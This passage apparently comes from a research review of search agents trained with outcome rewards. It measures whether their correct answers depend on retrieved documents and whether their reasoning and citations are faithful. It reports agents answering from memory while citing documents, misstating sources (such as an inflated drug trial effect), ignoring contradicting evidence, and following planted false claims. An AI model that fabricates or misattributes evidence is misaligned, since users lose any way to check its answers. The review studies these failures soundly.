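| Question set | Hit rate, 3B | Supported share, 3B | Supported share, 30B |
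|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 59.9 → 70.3 | 89.3 → 97.4 | 96.5 → 99.2 |
| TriviaQA | 60.2 → 73.6 | 86.1 → 95.5 | 96.0 → 98.3 |
| PopQA | 43.9 → 54.9 | 88.0 → 97.5 | 98.4 → 99.4 |
| HotpotQA | 42.3 → 46.9 | 76.8 → 79.3 | 90.7 → 92.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 33.6 → 33.8 | 46.7 → 55.1 | 74.5 → 78.4 |
| MuSiQue | 25.8 → 21.9 | 88.3 → 71.8 | 94.8 → 97.7 |
| Bamboogle | 35.2 → 19.2 | 84.0 → 42.9 | 86.2 → 93.2 |
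| Reported average | 43.0 → 45.8 | 75.0 → 76.9 | 89.3 → 92.3 |

At 3 billion parameters, the supported share rose on five of the seven sets but fell by a large amount on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. At 30 billion, it rose on all seven. Liu and colleagues emphasise the two falls and conclude that accuracy improves without grounding, though the problem looks milder across the whole table. They think the agent increasingly answers from parametric memory, and they blame the way outcome training distributes credit within a trajectory.

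The Bamboogle figure is also the least certain. The retrieved documents supported 21 of 25 correct answers before training and 15 of 35 afterwards. The 95% intervals are roughly 65% to 94% and 28% to 59%, so the supported share probably fell, but by an uncertain amount. These intervals reflect only chance variation in which questions are in the set, not differences between training runs. Liu and colleagues report variation between runs only for their own corrected method, whose exact match on Bamboogle had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over three runs.

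On MuSiQue, the agent's correct answers supported by the retrieved documents rose slightly, from 9.1% to 9.9% of questions, while its unsupported correct answers rose from about 1.2% to 3.9%. The share of correct answers that were supported therefore fell.

The averages depend on how they are calculated. Liu and colleagues multiply the average hit rate by the average accuracy given a hit. Averaging supported correctness over the sets instead gives the 3-billion-parameter model a supported share of 79.0% before training and 81.9% after it. A plain mean of the seven shares falls from 79.9% to 77.1%, but without Bamboogle it rises from 79.2% to 82.8%. Bamboogle has 125 of the 51,713 test questions but a seventh of the weight in each seven-set average. None of these changes is bigger than four points, so "about level" is a fair description of the 3-billion-parameter model.

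Averaged over the sets, outcome training raised the number of correct answers that appeared somewhere in the retrieved documents from about 25.0 to 32.2 per 100 questions. The number of correct answers missing from the documents rose from about 6.6 to 7.1, so nearly all of the net gain was in answers that the documents contained.

Exact match rose from 14.0% to 37.4%, while lenient accuracy rose only from about 31.7% to 39.3%. Most of the improvement in exact match therefore came from answering in the short form that the reference answers use, which a search agent can learn without getting better at finding or using evidence. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match rose from 10.7% to 34.9% while lenient accuracy stayed at about 37%. The lenient score probably overstates the untrained model's accuracy here, since a long answer that mentions both films in a comparison contains the right one.

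### Other measurements of outcome-trained agents

The most extreme case comes from *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), which studies a system in which several language models divide up the work of answering a question. In one variant, the model responsible for searching was trained with a reward for the final answer. After 300 training steps, the system made no search on 0.5% of 1,000 development questions. After 400 steps, it made no search on any of them. Exact match had fallen only from 26.0% to 21.8%, so about one answer in five was still correct even though the system had retrieved no documents to support it. On 20,000 test questions the trained system never searched, yet 99.5% of its records still contained subtasks and reports. This was a single configuration, and the experiment does not isolate which training choice caused the system to stop searching.

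Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, also ran a containment test on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent trained with an exact match reward. The answer text appeared in the retrieved passages for 59.5% of trajectories, and the agent's exact match score was 36.0%. That hit rate is almost 14 points higher than in Liu and colleagues' study, which used the same starting model and nearly the same recipe. The two teams trained separate agents with different search formats and may have weighted the question sets differently, so hit rates from different papers are hard to compare.

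Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the correct answers came after a hit, so one can't calculate a supported share. They do show where hits are scarce. About 23% of the trajectories contained a faulty search behaviour, meaning that the agent never searched, repeated a query, or wrote a query that the program could not run. The hit rate was 43.2% for these trajectories and 64.5% for the rest. But two-thirds of all the trajectories without a hit had none of these faults. The agent had searched in the proper format and still not found the answer. (Their split of exact match into 19.8% and 52.0% for the same two groups would average to about 44.5%, not 36.0%, so those two figures are best ignored.)

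*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* measured retrieval against documents that annotators had marked as evidence, using 2,000 multi-hop questions and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At each step of the trained agent's trajectories, the untrained model also wrote the next query from the same history. The outcome-trained agent's queries retrieved 37.2% of the annotated documents, while the untrained model's queries retrieved 41.7%. The trained agent's queries returned fewer documents that it had already seen. A lower score per query need not mean a lower hit rate over a whole trajectory, but outcome training evidently did not make this agent better at writing a query.

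*Clearing the FoG* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that search a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) instead of text. Annotators listed the facts behind each answer, so the share of them that an agent retrieves can be measured exactly. Without a reward for retrieving evidence, reinforcement learning raised that share by only 2.3 and 1.6 points on two benchmarks.

How many correct answers are unsupported also depends heavily on the questions. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026, a separate team from Liu and colleagues) tested six open-weight models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People have marked which documents are sufficient to derive each answer. When an agent missed those documents, it almost never answered correctly. Memory and guessing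 are of little use on such questions, so nearly all correct answers come with evidence. Liu and Zhu compared released models, not one model before and after outcome training, so their study doesn't show what the training did. But it suggests that the 23% of unsupported answers in the easier sets is partly due to the sets themselves.

### How good is the containment test?

Liu and colleagues checked the test on 90,447 HotpotQA questions used for training. They ran it on the documents that annotators had marked as evidence, where it should always find the answer. It failed on 3,269 questions (3.61%). Without the 5,481 questions whose answer is "yes" or "no", it failed on only 34 of 84,966 (0.040%), all because of formatting problems such as unusual punctuation.

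For yes/no questions, neither passing nor failing the test shows whether the documents support the answer. The audit figures imply that 3,235 of these questions failed and the other 2,246 (41%) passed. The passes are probably due to the letters "no" occurring inside ordinary words such as "known". Yes/no questions are only 3.23% of the training questions, so they can't distort the results much on NQ or HotpotQA.

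HotpotQA suits this audit because, apart from the yes/no questions, its answers are mostly phrases copied from the documents. The containment test will miss an answer that a reader has to work out, such as George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out. The many comparison questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA are also a problem for the test, which Liu and colleagues say partly explains why every agent has a low supported share on that set. The 55.1% for the trained 3-billion-parameter agent is therefore a poor estimate of how often its answers have evidence.

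The audit measured missed evidence but not false hits, in which a passage contains the answer's words but does not support the answer. False hits are more likely when the answer is short, since a two-digit number, for example, appears in many passages about other things. Of the 169,615 training answers, 15.7% have at most four characters, 3.3% have at most two, and 9.6% are just numbers. False hits should also be more common for agents that search more, because the test scans more text. This could explain some of the rise in the supported share on NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA, where the hit rate rose by 10 points or more.

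In two of the printed trajectories, the retrieved passages contain the reference answer but don't support it. One MuSiQue question asks for the castle in the birthplace of the performer of *The Speckless Sky*. The agent learned that the performer was Jane Siberry, failed twice to find her birthplace, and then searched for well-known castles in Canada. That search returned a passage about Casa Loma, a Toronto neighbourhood named after a castle. Casa Loma is the reference answer, so the test counts this as a hit. But no printed passage says that Siberry was born in Toronto, so the documents give no reason to choose that castle over any other in Canada. The cue-ball trajectory has the same defect, because the question was about pool and the white cue balls in its printed passages are used in kaisa.

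*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* checked for annotated evidence documents instead of matching text. Of 9,000 training questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, 3,321 had annotated evidence that was missing from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that the agents search. During outcome training, the agent still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, and 831 (25%) correctly in every attempt. The researchers attribute most of this to parametric memory. The counts are an upper estimate of answers from memory, because another page in the corpus may state the same fact and a guess on a comparison question has an even chance of being right. Still, the agent clearly got many answers from somewhere other than the annotated evidence.

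The containment test understates the supported share when it misses answers that are inferred or come from comparisons, and overstates it when it counts stray matches. Without an audit of false hits, we can't say which error is larger. The share is most informative for datasets such as PopQA, whose answers are mostly names, and least informative for 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### Evidence found, but the answer wrong

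An agent can also retrieve the answer and then fail to give it. For the 3-billion-parameter agent, this happened on about 18.0% of questions before outcome training and 13.6% after it, averaged over the seven sets. Its accuracy given a hit rose from 55.3% to 66.0%, while its hit rate rose by less than three points, so it gained mostly by making better use of what it found. The 30-billion-parameter agent gained mostly by retrieving the answer more often. Its hit rate rose from 57.2% to 65.1%, but its accuracy given a hit stayed at about 68% to 69%, so the share of questions where it retrieved the answer but answered wrongly rose from about 16.8% to 19.9%.

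Training changes which questions have hits, and the new hits may be on harder questions, so a change in accuracy given a hit is only a rough sign of how well an agent reads. Accuracy given a hit also varies a lot between datasets. After training, the 3-billion-parameter agent answered 87.6% of questions correctly after a hit on TriviaQA, but only 45.1% on MuSiQue, where finding the text of the final answer does not supply the earlier facts needed to reach it.

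The problem appears even larger in Wang and colleagues' figures. There, 59.5% of trajectories had a hit but only 36.0% earned an exact match, so at least 23.5% had a hit and failed exact match. Some of those answers were probably correct but worded differently. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) gives the same caution about its own errors. In its experiments, language models chose which of the available paragraphs to read, and 2,758 of 6,000 answers failed exact match. In 1,510 of these cases (55%), the model had read every paragraph that annotators considered necessary, though an unknown number of those 1,510 answers were correct but worded differently.

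Liu and Zhu separated the two kinds of failure on harder questions without matching text. They call an error a retrieval gap if the agent never retrieved a document sufficient to derive the answer, and a utilization gap if it retrieved at least one. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of errors for five of the six models and 48.0% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These counts include attempts that ended without an answer. When Liu and Zhu left those out, the share of retrieval gaps for Kimi K2.6 fell to 24.4%, so most of its wrong answers came after it had retrieved sufficient evidence.

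Returning more documents per search doesn't clearly improve accuracy. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave two agents a wrong hint on each of 100 questions and increased the number of documents per search from five to 20. The share of the documents containing the evidence that the searches returned rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 6.0. The agents were also no more likely to open one of those documents and read it in full.

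## Does the agent's reasoning agree with the documents it has just read?

The agent that took red to be the cue ball's colour had the right passages but misread them. Outcome rewards penalise such a mistake only when it makes the answer wrong, so measuring how often reasoning departs from the documents requires comparing the two directly. Xu and colleagues made this comparison in *Beyond Correctness* for published versions of three search agents, Search-R1, DeSA and ReSearch. Another team trained ReSearch with reinforcement learning on similar questions.

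### Three links in a trajectory

Xu and colleagues examine the points where one kind of text leads to another. We call these the query link, the document link and the answer link.

| Link | What it connects | When it fails | Scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query link | A block of reasoning and the search query after it | The query does not follow from a gap in knowledge that the reasoning states or implies | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as LLM judge; an entailment model |
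| Document link | Retrieved documents and the block of reasoning after them | The reasoning ignores the documents, contradicts them or makes claims they do not support | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as LLM judge; the distilled scorer that imitates Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Answer link | The last block of reasoning and the final answer | The reasoning does not back the answer | A substring match; an entailment model |

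In the Sydney Opera House example, the trajectory *shown* passes on every link. The agent reasons that it needs Utzon's birthplace and searches for it, the passage gives Copenhagen, and the agent repeats this in its reasoning and its answer. In the trajectory *missing*, the query and answer links pass, but the document link probably fails.

Only the document link uses the retrieved documents. The answer link compares the answer with the agent's own reasoning, so "Copenhagen" also passes in *missing* and *misstated*. An agent that invented a birthplace in its reasoning and repeated it as its answer would score perfectly on the answer link.

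### How the published agents score

The table lists the NQ score first and the HotpotQA score second. Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged the query and document links, and the substring match scored the answer link.

| Agent | Exact match | Query link | Document link | Answer link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B | 0.480 / 0.433 | 0.935 / 0.817 | 0.685 / 0.564 | 0.808 / 0.774 |
| Search-R1 7B with format reward | 0.488 / 0.436 | 0.906 / 0.827 | 0.241 / 0.236 | 0.032 / 0.122 |
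| ReSearch 7B | 0.396 / 0.406 | 0.869 / 0.808 | 0.707 / 0.586 | 0.877 / 0.912 |
| DeSA 7B | 0.468 / 0.424 | 0.627 / 0.256 | 0.255 / 0.160 | 0.575 / 0.485 |
| DeSA 3B | 0.375 / 0.352 | 0.705 / 0.361 | 0.182 / 0.081 | 0.452 / 0.688 |

For Search-R1 and ReSearch, the link between the retrieved documents and the reasoning is the weakest of the three. Claude judged that Search-R1's reasoning took account of the documents in 68.5% of cases on NQ and 56.4% on HotpotQA. ReSearch scored about two percentage points higher on both, but the judge makes errors, so this difference is too small to rank the two agents.

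Their queries mostly follow from their reasoning. When Xu and colleagues looked at the failures, they found that the agent had usually written no reasoning about its next query, rather than reasoning that pointed somewhere else. They do not count this as unfaithful, so the query link's scores may understate how well these agents search for what they think they need. (One pair of published scores looks like a copying error. The instruction-tuned version of ReSearch has query-link scores of 0.808 and 0.583 on NQ, from the LLM judge and the entailment model, and these are exactly Search-R1's two answer-link scores on NQ.)

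DeSA's queries are less well motivated, especially on HotpotQA, where Claude judged only 25.6% of the 7-billion-parameter version's queries to be well motivated. The link between DeSA's reasoning and the documents it retrieves is also far weaker than Search-R1's, although its exact match on NQ is only 1.2 points lower. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent's reasoning draws on its documents.

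DeSA's scores should not be blamed on outcome rewards. Xu and colleagues describe it as an outcome-trained agent, but Wang and colleagues, who built it, designed its training to treat searching and answering separately and named their paper *Beyond Outcome Reward*. The case studies Xu and colleagues print all come from Search-R1, so they do not show what DeSA writes after reading its documents.

### Correct answers with almost no reasoning

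One Search-R1 variant adds a format reward, which gives credit for putting the reasoning, queries and answer in the required form. It is slightly more accurate than the standard version on both question sets, but on NQ its document link is 0.241, compared with 0.685 for the standard version, and its answer link is 0.032, compared with 0.808.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model moving on to the next query without discussing the documents. In one example, the reasoning after the retrieved documents only repeats the task, which was to find the first person to win the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model also tends to keep searching until it reaches its limit and the program forces it to answer. Its last block of reasoning is then another note about what to look for, so it seldom contains the answer.

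On NQ, the variant answered 48.8% of questions correctly, but only 3.2% of its answers appeared in its last block of reasoning. Even if all of those were correct, more than nine in ten of its correct answers were missing from that reasoning. The missing answers may have come from the documents, because a language model can read a passage and answer from it without writing out any reasoning first.

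A low document-link score can therefore mean that an agent wrote too little to check, rather than that it disregarded the evidence. In either case, users can no longer follow how the agent got from the passages to its answer. But the passages might still support the answer, and the containment test could show whether they contain the answer's text.

### Different scores for the same agent

In a later table, Xu and colleagues compare Search-R1 with agents they trained themselves. The document-link scores in this table differ from the earlier ones.

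| Agent and question set | First table, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | First table, distilled scorer | Later table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, NQ | 0.685 | 0.712 | 0.762 |
| Search-R1, HotpotQA | 0.564 | 0.575 | 0.614 |
| Format variant, NQ | 0.241 | 0.339 | 0.429 |
| Format variant, HotpotQA | 0.236 | 0.302 | 0.364 |

Xu and colleagues write that they used the distilled scorer for all evaluation after training it, so it should have produced the later table. But the later scores are four to nine points higher than the same scorer's results in the first table, and they do not explain why. They reran the agents, which changes the trajectories a little, but exact match moved by at most 0.6 points in these four cases. They may have used another version of the scorer, or averaged differently over trajectories with several blocks of reasoning.

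The standard Search-R1 scores higher than the format variant in both tables, by 44 points on NQ in Claude's scores and by 33 points in the later table. Claude's scores are safer for comparing agents because the distilled scorer was trained only on Search-R1's trajectories. Scores from the two tables are not directly comparable, since Search-R1's own score on NQ differs by about eight points between them.

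The later table is still useful because it covers all seven question sets. Search-R1's document link scores 0.762 on NQ, 0.745 on TriviaQA, 0.695 on PopQA, 0.651 on Bamboogle, 0.614 on HotpotQA, 0.442 on MuSiQue and 0.349 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Apart from the tiny Bamboogle set, the scores are roughly in line with how often search finds the answer. Liu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agent retrieved the answer text for more than half of the questions in NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA, but for only 34% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22% in MuSiQue.

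This pattern has two plausible explanations. When the passages are irrelevant, an agent has little to discuss and may move on, which a judge could mark as ignoring the documents. It may also fill the gap with a fact from parametric memory, as in *missing*. The score does not distinguish the first case, which is harmless, from the second, which a user would want to know about. The distilled scorer was also trained only on NQ and HotpotQA examples, so its verdicts on the other five sets are less certain.

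### Ignored, contradicted or invented?

The judge gives each document link a 1 or a 0. A 0 can mean that the agent ignored the passages, contradicted them or added something of its own, so the scores don't separate misreporting from other failures. Search-R1 failed in 31.5% of cases on NQ, but we cannot conclude that it misreported its documents in all of them. The format variant shows that an agent can fail most of the time by writing almost nothing.

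The rate of misreporting could also be higher than 31.5%, because the prompt that Xu and colleagues gave the judge, read literally, allows it to pass reasoning that discusses a passage but gets it wrong.

One trajectory they print shows how hard it can be to apply a single label. The question asks for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The search returned two copies of a passage about the banker Walter E. Sachs, who was born "to Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman", and one passage about an unrelated heiress. The agent reasoned that the results were mostly about Walter Sachs and contained no information about Louisa Goldman's husband or his title. It decided to try a different approach, but sent the same query again and then answered "partner".

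Xu and colleagues present this as reasoning that clearly contradicts the evidence, which is partly true. The passage names Samuel Sachs as the father of her son, but it doesn't give his title, so the agent was right that the title was missing. The "partner" in the passage is her son, Walter, who was a partner at Goldman Sachs. If the agent took its answer from there, it attached a fact to the wrong person without writing anything a reader could check.

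The other links are no easier to grade here. The answer link fails because "partner" appears nowhere in the reasoning. Xu and colleagues cite the trajectory as an example of a sound query link, because the agent describes what it needs before searching. But a strict reader could fail that link too, because the agent promised a different approach and then repeated itself. A judge who took the document link's instruction literally might even pass the reasoning, because it begins with a summary of the search results.

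In their second example, the agent's answer does not follow from its reasoning. The question asks which genre people associate with Wim Schuhmacher. The agent searched twice for Schuhmacher and his genre, then ran a garbled third search about "real time". Its last reasoning settled on parapsychology, but it answered "reality television". The substring match detects this mismatch. It would have passed the trajectory if the agent had answered "parapsychology", however little the documents supported that.

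### How often reasoning has no basis in the documents

In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured a related failure over whole trajectories, which they call evidence fabrication: reasoning that is not grounded in the retrieved information. They instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the reasoning steps or the final answer depended on facts in the retrieved text, regardless of whether the answer was correct. They averaged the results over four runs.

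Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent from the published code, and the judge found 16.08% of its trajectories ungrounded. The rate was about 13% for IKEA, an agent that learns to combine its own knowledge with search, and about 11% for AutoRefine, whose training includes a reward for what it retrieves. Search-R1's rate was 7.57% when its answer was correct and 24.14% when it was wrong.

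These three rates imply that about 49% of the answers counted as correct. That is well above the agent's average exact match of 0.372, so the researchers probably used a more lenient test of correctness for the split or gave the larger question sets more weight. The rates also imply that about 3.7% of all trajectories were ungrounded but correct, a little under a quarter of the ungrounded ones. The other ungrounded trajectories ended in wrong answers, so an outcome reward gives them no credit.

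The 7.57% is lower than the share of correct answers that the containment test found missing from the documents, which was about 23% for an agent of the same size. Part of the gap comes from the comparison questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the containment test often fails even when the documents contain the evidence. The wording of the judge's instructions probably matters too. In *missing*, the reasoning takes the architect's name from a passage and only the birthplace from memory, so the judge might well call it grounded because some steps depend on the documents. The 7.57% is better understood as the share of correct answers for which the judge found no contribution from the documents.

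The same difference helps explain why Xu and colleagues report far more failures for Search-R1. Their judge looks at the reasoning after a retrieval, while the judge in *SOAR* can pass a whole trajectory that has one ungrounded step. The agents and the judges also differ in size. Both studies use a single yes-or-no label, so neither counts contradictions.

Huang and colleagues also trained agents with misleading documents in place of the correct ones for 5% of the training questions, all of which the model could answer from memory. The rate of ungrounded trajectories rose from 16.08% to 18.23% for Search-R1, and by 1.5 to 1.8 points for IKEA and AutoRefine. Agents earned the reward on those questions by disregarding what they read, and they seem to have kept doing so in testing, though the effect is small.

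### Before and after outcome training

The studies so far compare finished agents, so they cannot show whether outcome training made the reasoning less faithful to the documents. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) make a more direct comparison in *MedAgent-R1*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search medical sources by imitating example trajectories, using only those with correct answers and claims that an entailment model found supported. They then continued training with reinforcement learning on an outcome reward alone.

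Before each answer, the agent summarizes its evidence as a list of claims with citations to retrieved documents. On 800 questions, GPT-5.5 judged whether the cited documents supported each claim, and its verdicts agreed well with those of physicians (kappa 0.82). The share of claims that were uncited or not supported by their citations rose from 16.5% before outcome training to 31.8% after it. Over the same training, accuracy on multiple-choice and similar medical questions rose from 69.6% to 74.6%.

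The 31.8% rate is also higher than the original model's 17.7% with ordinary retrieval, so the rise more than undoes the benefit of the carefully filtered examples. Search-R1's rate on the same questions was 25.2%, but this is harder to interpret because Search-R1 was trained on general questions about Wikipedia and had no medical training.

This measure also combines two faults, since it rises both when an agent stops adding citations and when an agent misquotes a clinical trial. Missing citations are unlikely to be the whole explanation, given two other results. In GPT-5.5's ratings of the answers from 0 to 5, average factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82 while average correctness rose from 3.78 to 4.38. The summaries also covered less of the evidence that physicians thought a good explanation should include.

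Chen and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show why misreporting matters even when the answer is correct. An agent recommends the right heart drug but says it reduces cardiovascular events by 38%, when the trial showed 14%. A doctor who believed this might monitor the patient less closely or dismiss other treatments. They do not report how many of the unsupported claims contradicted their source in this way.

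### Counting misreadings

Audits of wrong answers come closer to counting misreadings separately. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) classifies 3,273 errors by agents that search document collections and can interpret images as well as text. In 28.8% of the errors, the agent found the right page but still gave a wrong answer. It had the wrong document in 35.7%, had the right document but the wrong page in 23.0%, and refused to answer in 12.6%. A wrong answer from the right page could be a misreading or a mistake in combining facts from several pages.

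*SGR-Bench* (2026) has a stricter category, "in-page evidence misreading", which applies only when the agent reached the correct page or table and misread something on it, such as a value or a field. The paper reports a manual audit of 176 trajectories from eight command-line agents, in which each failed run received one label for its earliest unrecoverable error. Runs that gathered the right evidence but failed to connect it received a different label. For their long searches, Liu and Zhu make a broader distinction between errors made after the agent had retrieved all the documents it needed to answer and errors made after it had retrieved only some of them.

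An agent can also ignore a document because it never opened it, so asking whether its reasoning agrees with the documents makes sense only once it has read them. Search-R1 pastes the retrieved passages into the model's context, but many agents see only short snippets and must choose to open the full text. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, studied 12,000 trajectories from agents of this kind on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They separated wrong answers given after skipping the evidence from wrong answers given after reading the right document. The two problems occurred together in only 11% to 13% of cases. When they forced the agent to read something between searching and answering, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points on trajectories that would otherwise have skipped reading.

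These audits examine only wrong answers, so they would miss a trajectory like *misstated*, where the agent misreads a passage but answers correctly by luck. None compares an agent before and after outcome training. They show that misreading is common enough to deserve its own label, but they don't measure how often it happens in the agents that Xu and colleagues scored.

### When documents conflict with each other or with the agent

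Contradiction is easiest to see when an agent has already settled on an answer. In a trajectory from *SearchAtlas* (2026), an agent decided without evidence that a set of clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. It then retrieved facts that contradicted the question's constraints but kept collecting material about the same candidate. The trajectory still scored highly on the paper's measure of organisation, because the agent pursued its wrong candidate in an orderly way. A search can therefore be well organised and still contain a contradiction that comparing it with the question would reveal.

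An agent's reasoning can also disagree with its documents when its answer is correct. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes four trajectories that all answer "1945" and receive an outcome reward of 1. In one, the agent ignores a retrieved document that conflicts with its answer. In another, it cites the conflicting document as support. The second is worse for users, who would have no reason to doubt the citation unless they opened it. Both should fail under the definition of the document link, and the score would not distinguish them.

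An agent that accurately repeats a false claim from its documents agrees with them but is still wrong. *EchoSpec* (2026) planted several copies of a false claim among the search results and tested whether three agents would follow it. With eight copies, agents that had not retrieved the primary evidence adopted the false claim in 70% to 85% of cases. Agents that had retrieved it weighed it well. The copies misled agents mainly by filling the top results and ending the search early. The share of trajectories that reached the primary evidence fell from between 53% and 72% with one copy to between 20% and 31% with eight.

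Sometimes the documents do not contain the answer, and outcome training appears to make agents less likely to say so. *EchoSpec* deleted the evidence for some questions and counted how often a model declined to answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model declined 47% of the time before training with the Search-R1 recipe. Within 100 training steps, this rate had fallen to between 3% and 14% in three runs. The released Search-R1 model also declines less often than the model it started from, by 5 to 15 percentage points on each of the seven question sets.

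## Would the answer have been the same without the documents?

A trajectory does not reveal evidence dependence, since the *shown* and *already known* cases in the Sydney Opera House example have identical trajectories. Researchers measure this dependence by changing the documents and having the model answer again.

### How a document can contain the answer and change nothing

An answer may be the same without a document, most obviously because the model already knew the fact from training. The agent may also have learned the fact earlier in the same trajectory, in which case a later passage that repeats it adds nothing.

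Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, looked for such passages using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent that was prompted to search, with no reinforcement learning. For each passage the agent read while answering 1,000 HotpotQA questions, they removed that passage, kept everything before it, and reran the rest of the trajectory. They then combined the effects on the quality of the final answer, the amount of annotated evidence that the next query found, and the number of turns into one score. They also gave each passage to a model with no other context to see whether it helped that model answer the question.

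Only 770 of the 23,322 passages helped on their own, mostly because one HotpotQA passage usually holds only one of the two facts needed. In 508 of these cases (66%), deleting the passage did not hurt the agent on balance. For example, one question asked for the party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. The agent had already read that Linda Lingle was the first Republican governor since 1962, so it did not need a later passage about her party, even though that passage was accurate and relevant.

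If two passages both give Copenhagen as the birthplace, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, even if the answer came entirely from the documents. The 66% therefore does not show that the agent ignored its documents that often. Testing whether an answer depends on the documents as a whole requires changing every passage that contains the fact.

A passage can also help the agent without containing the answer. One that names Lingle as governor but omits her party cannot answer the question, yet it gives the agent the name it needs for its next query. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such passages bridge evidence and put 36% of the passages in this group. That figure is probably too high. Deleting a passage hurt the agent about as often when the passage was useful on its own (34%) as when it was not (37%), and the final answers were slightly better on average after a deletion. Much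 of the effect may come from the agent taking a different path whenever its input changes.

### Deleting, replacing and blanking

Let $C$ be everything in the model's context just before it answers, $T(C)$ the same context after an edit to the documents, and $A(T(C))$ the answer the model then gives. If $\hat a$ is the original answer and $N$ the normalisation used for exact match, the answer depends on the edited material when

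$$N(\hat a) \neq N(A(T(C))).$$

We can delete the passages, replace the fact that gives the answer, or blank out the text but keep the search result's structure. The table shows the answers we would expect in the opera house example if the model could no longer see its earlier reasoning.

| Edit | What the model sees | *Shown* | *Already known* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | No passages | Aarhus | Copenhagen |
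| Replace | A passage giving Odense as Utzon's birthplace | Odense | Copenhagen or Odense |
| Blank | A search result with no usable text | Aarhus | Copenhagen |

Deletion tests whether the model needed the documents, whereas replacement tests whether the documents can override the answer it would otherwise give. A model that would answer Copenhagen without documents may still answer Odense if a passage gives Odense. The replacement test would then count its original answer as dependent on the documents, even though the model could have given it without them.

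The result also depends on how much of the trajectory researchers rerun. If they rerun only the answer, the model still sees the agent's earlier reasoning, which in *shown* already contains the word "Copenhagen". The model could copy it from there, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the answer didn't depend on the documents. If they rerun the rest of the trajectory, the agent can search again and find the same fact elsewhere. Its answer would then stay the same even though it still came from documents.

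Cheng and colleagues measured how much an agent's earlier reasoning hides its answer's dependence on the retrieved documents. Their deletion test removes the retrieved passages but keeps the question, the queries and the reasoning. On NQ, this changed a 3-billion-parameter model's answers in 72.4% of the trajectories they checked. Deleting the intermediate reasoning as well changed the answers in 74.7%, and the two versions of the test agreed on 95.3% of trajectories. Results were similar on HotpotQA and with a 7-billion-parameter model, so the earlier reasoning hides little dependence in these short trajectories. The result might differ for agents that write long notes between searches.

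They also checked whether the sampling method affected the test. The original answer was sampled randomly, while the new one was the model's most likely answer, so the two could differ by chance. When both answers were sampled the same way, the test result stayed the same for 93% to 96% of trajectories.

### Citations added after the fact

The usual citation checks test only whether the cited document supports the statement, not whether the statement came from that document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that this is not enough. They call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

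One concern is post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then finds a document that matches. Suppose a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and retrieves a document that says so. If it answers from memory and then cites the document, the citation looks the same as one from a model that got the fact by reading it. A model that matches only on words might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife, and checking whether the document supports the answer would catch that mistake. Such checks therefore detect post-rationalization only when the model cites a document that doesn't support the answer.

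Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The model first answered NQ questions from five passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor Penguin", appended it without any context to a different document, and had the model answer again with the altered document among its passages. The original phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers, and in those cases the researchers counted how often the model cited the altered document.

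| Document that received the phrase | Share citing it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues' test shows that a matching phrase in a document on the right topic was often enough for the model to cite the document, even though the phrase stated no fact there. The test does not establish their conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, because the model may have taken the phrase from the original passage and added the altered document as a second citation.

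The method also made it easy for the model to add citations afterward, because Cohere's recommended prompt has it write its answer first without citations and then with them. Wallat and colleagues call their test preliminary because it assumes that inserting the phrase does not change how the model produces its answer. Command R+ is also not a search agent trained with an outcome reward, so the percentages do not carry over to agents such as Search-R1. But the argument applies to any agent that cites, because a correct citation is consistent with both *shown* and *already known*.

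### Replacing the fact

Cheng and colleagues ran a replacement test on search agents before and after outcome training:

1. They kept only trajectories in which the agent searched at least once and answered correctly.
2. In the retrieved documents that contained the reference answer, they replaced it with another entity or value.
3. The model answered again from the modified documents.
4. They classified the new answer as following the planted fact, keeping the original answer, or giving something else.

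The unchanged share is the fraction of these trajectories in which the model kept its original answer. A lower share suggests greater dependence on the documents. The table compares an untrained model prompted to search with the paper's version of Search-R1. The Search-R1 figures are averages over four training runs.

| Question set and model size | Exact match, prompted | Exact match, Search-R1 | Unchanged share, prompted | Unchanged share, Search-R1 |
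|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, 3 billion | 0.250 | 0.352 | 6.9% | 4.9% |
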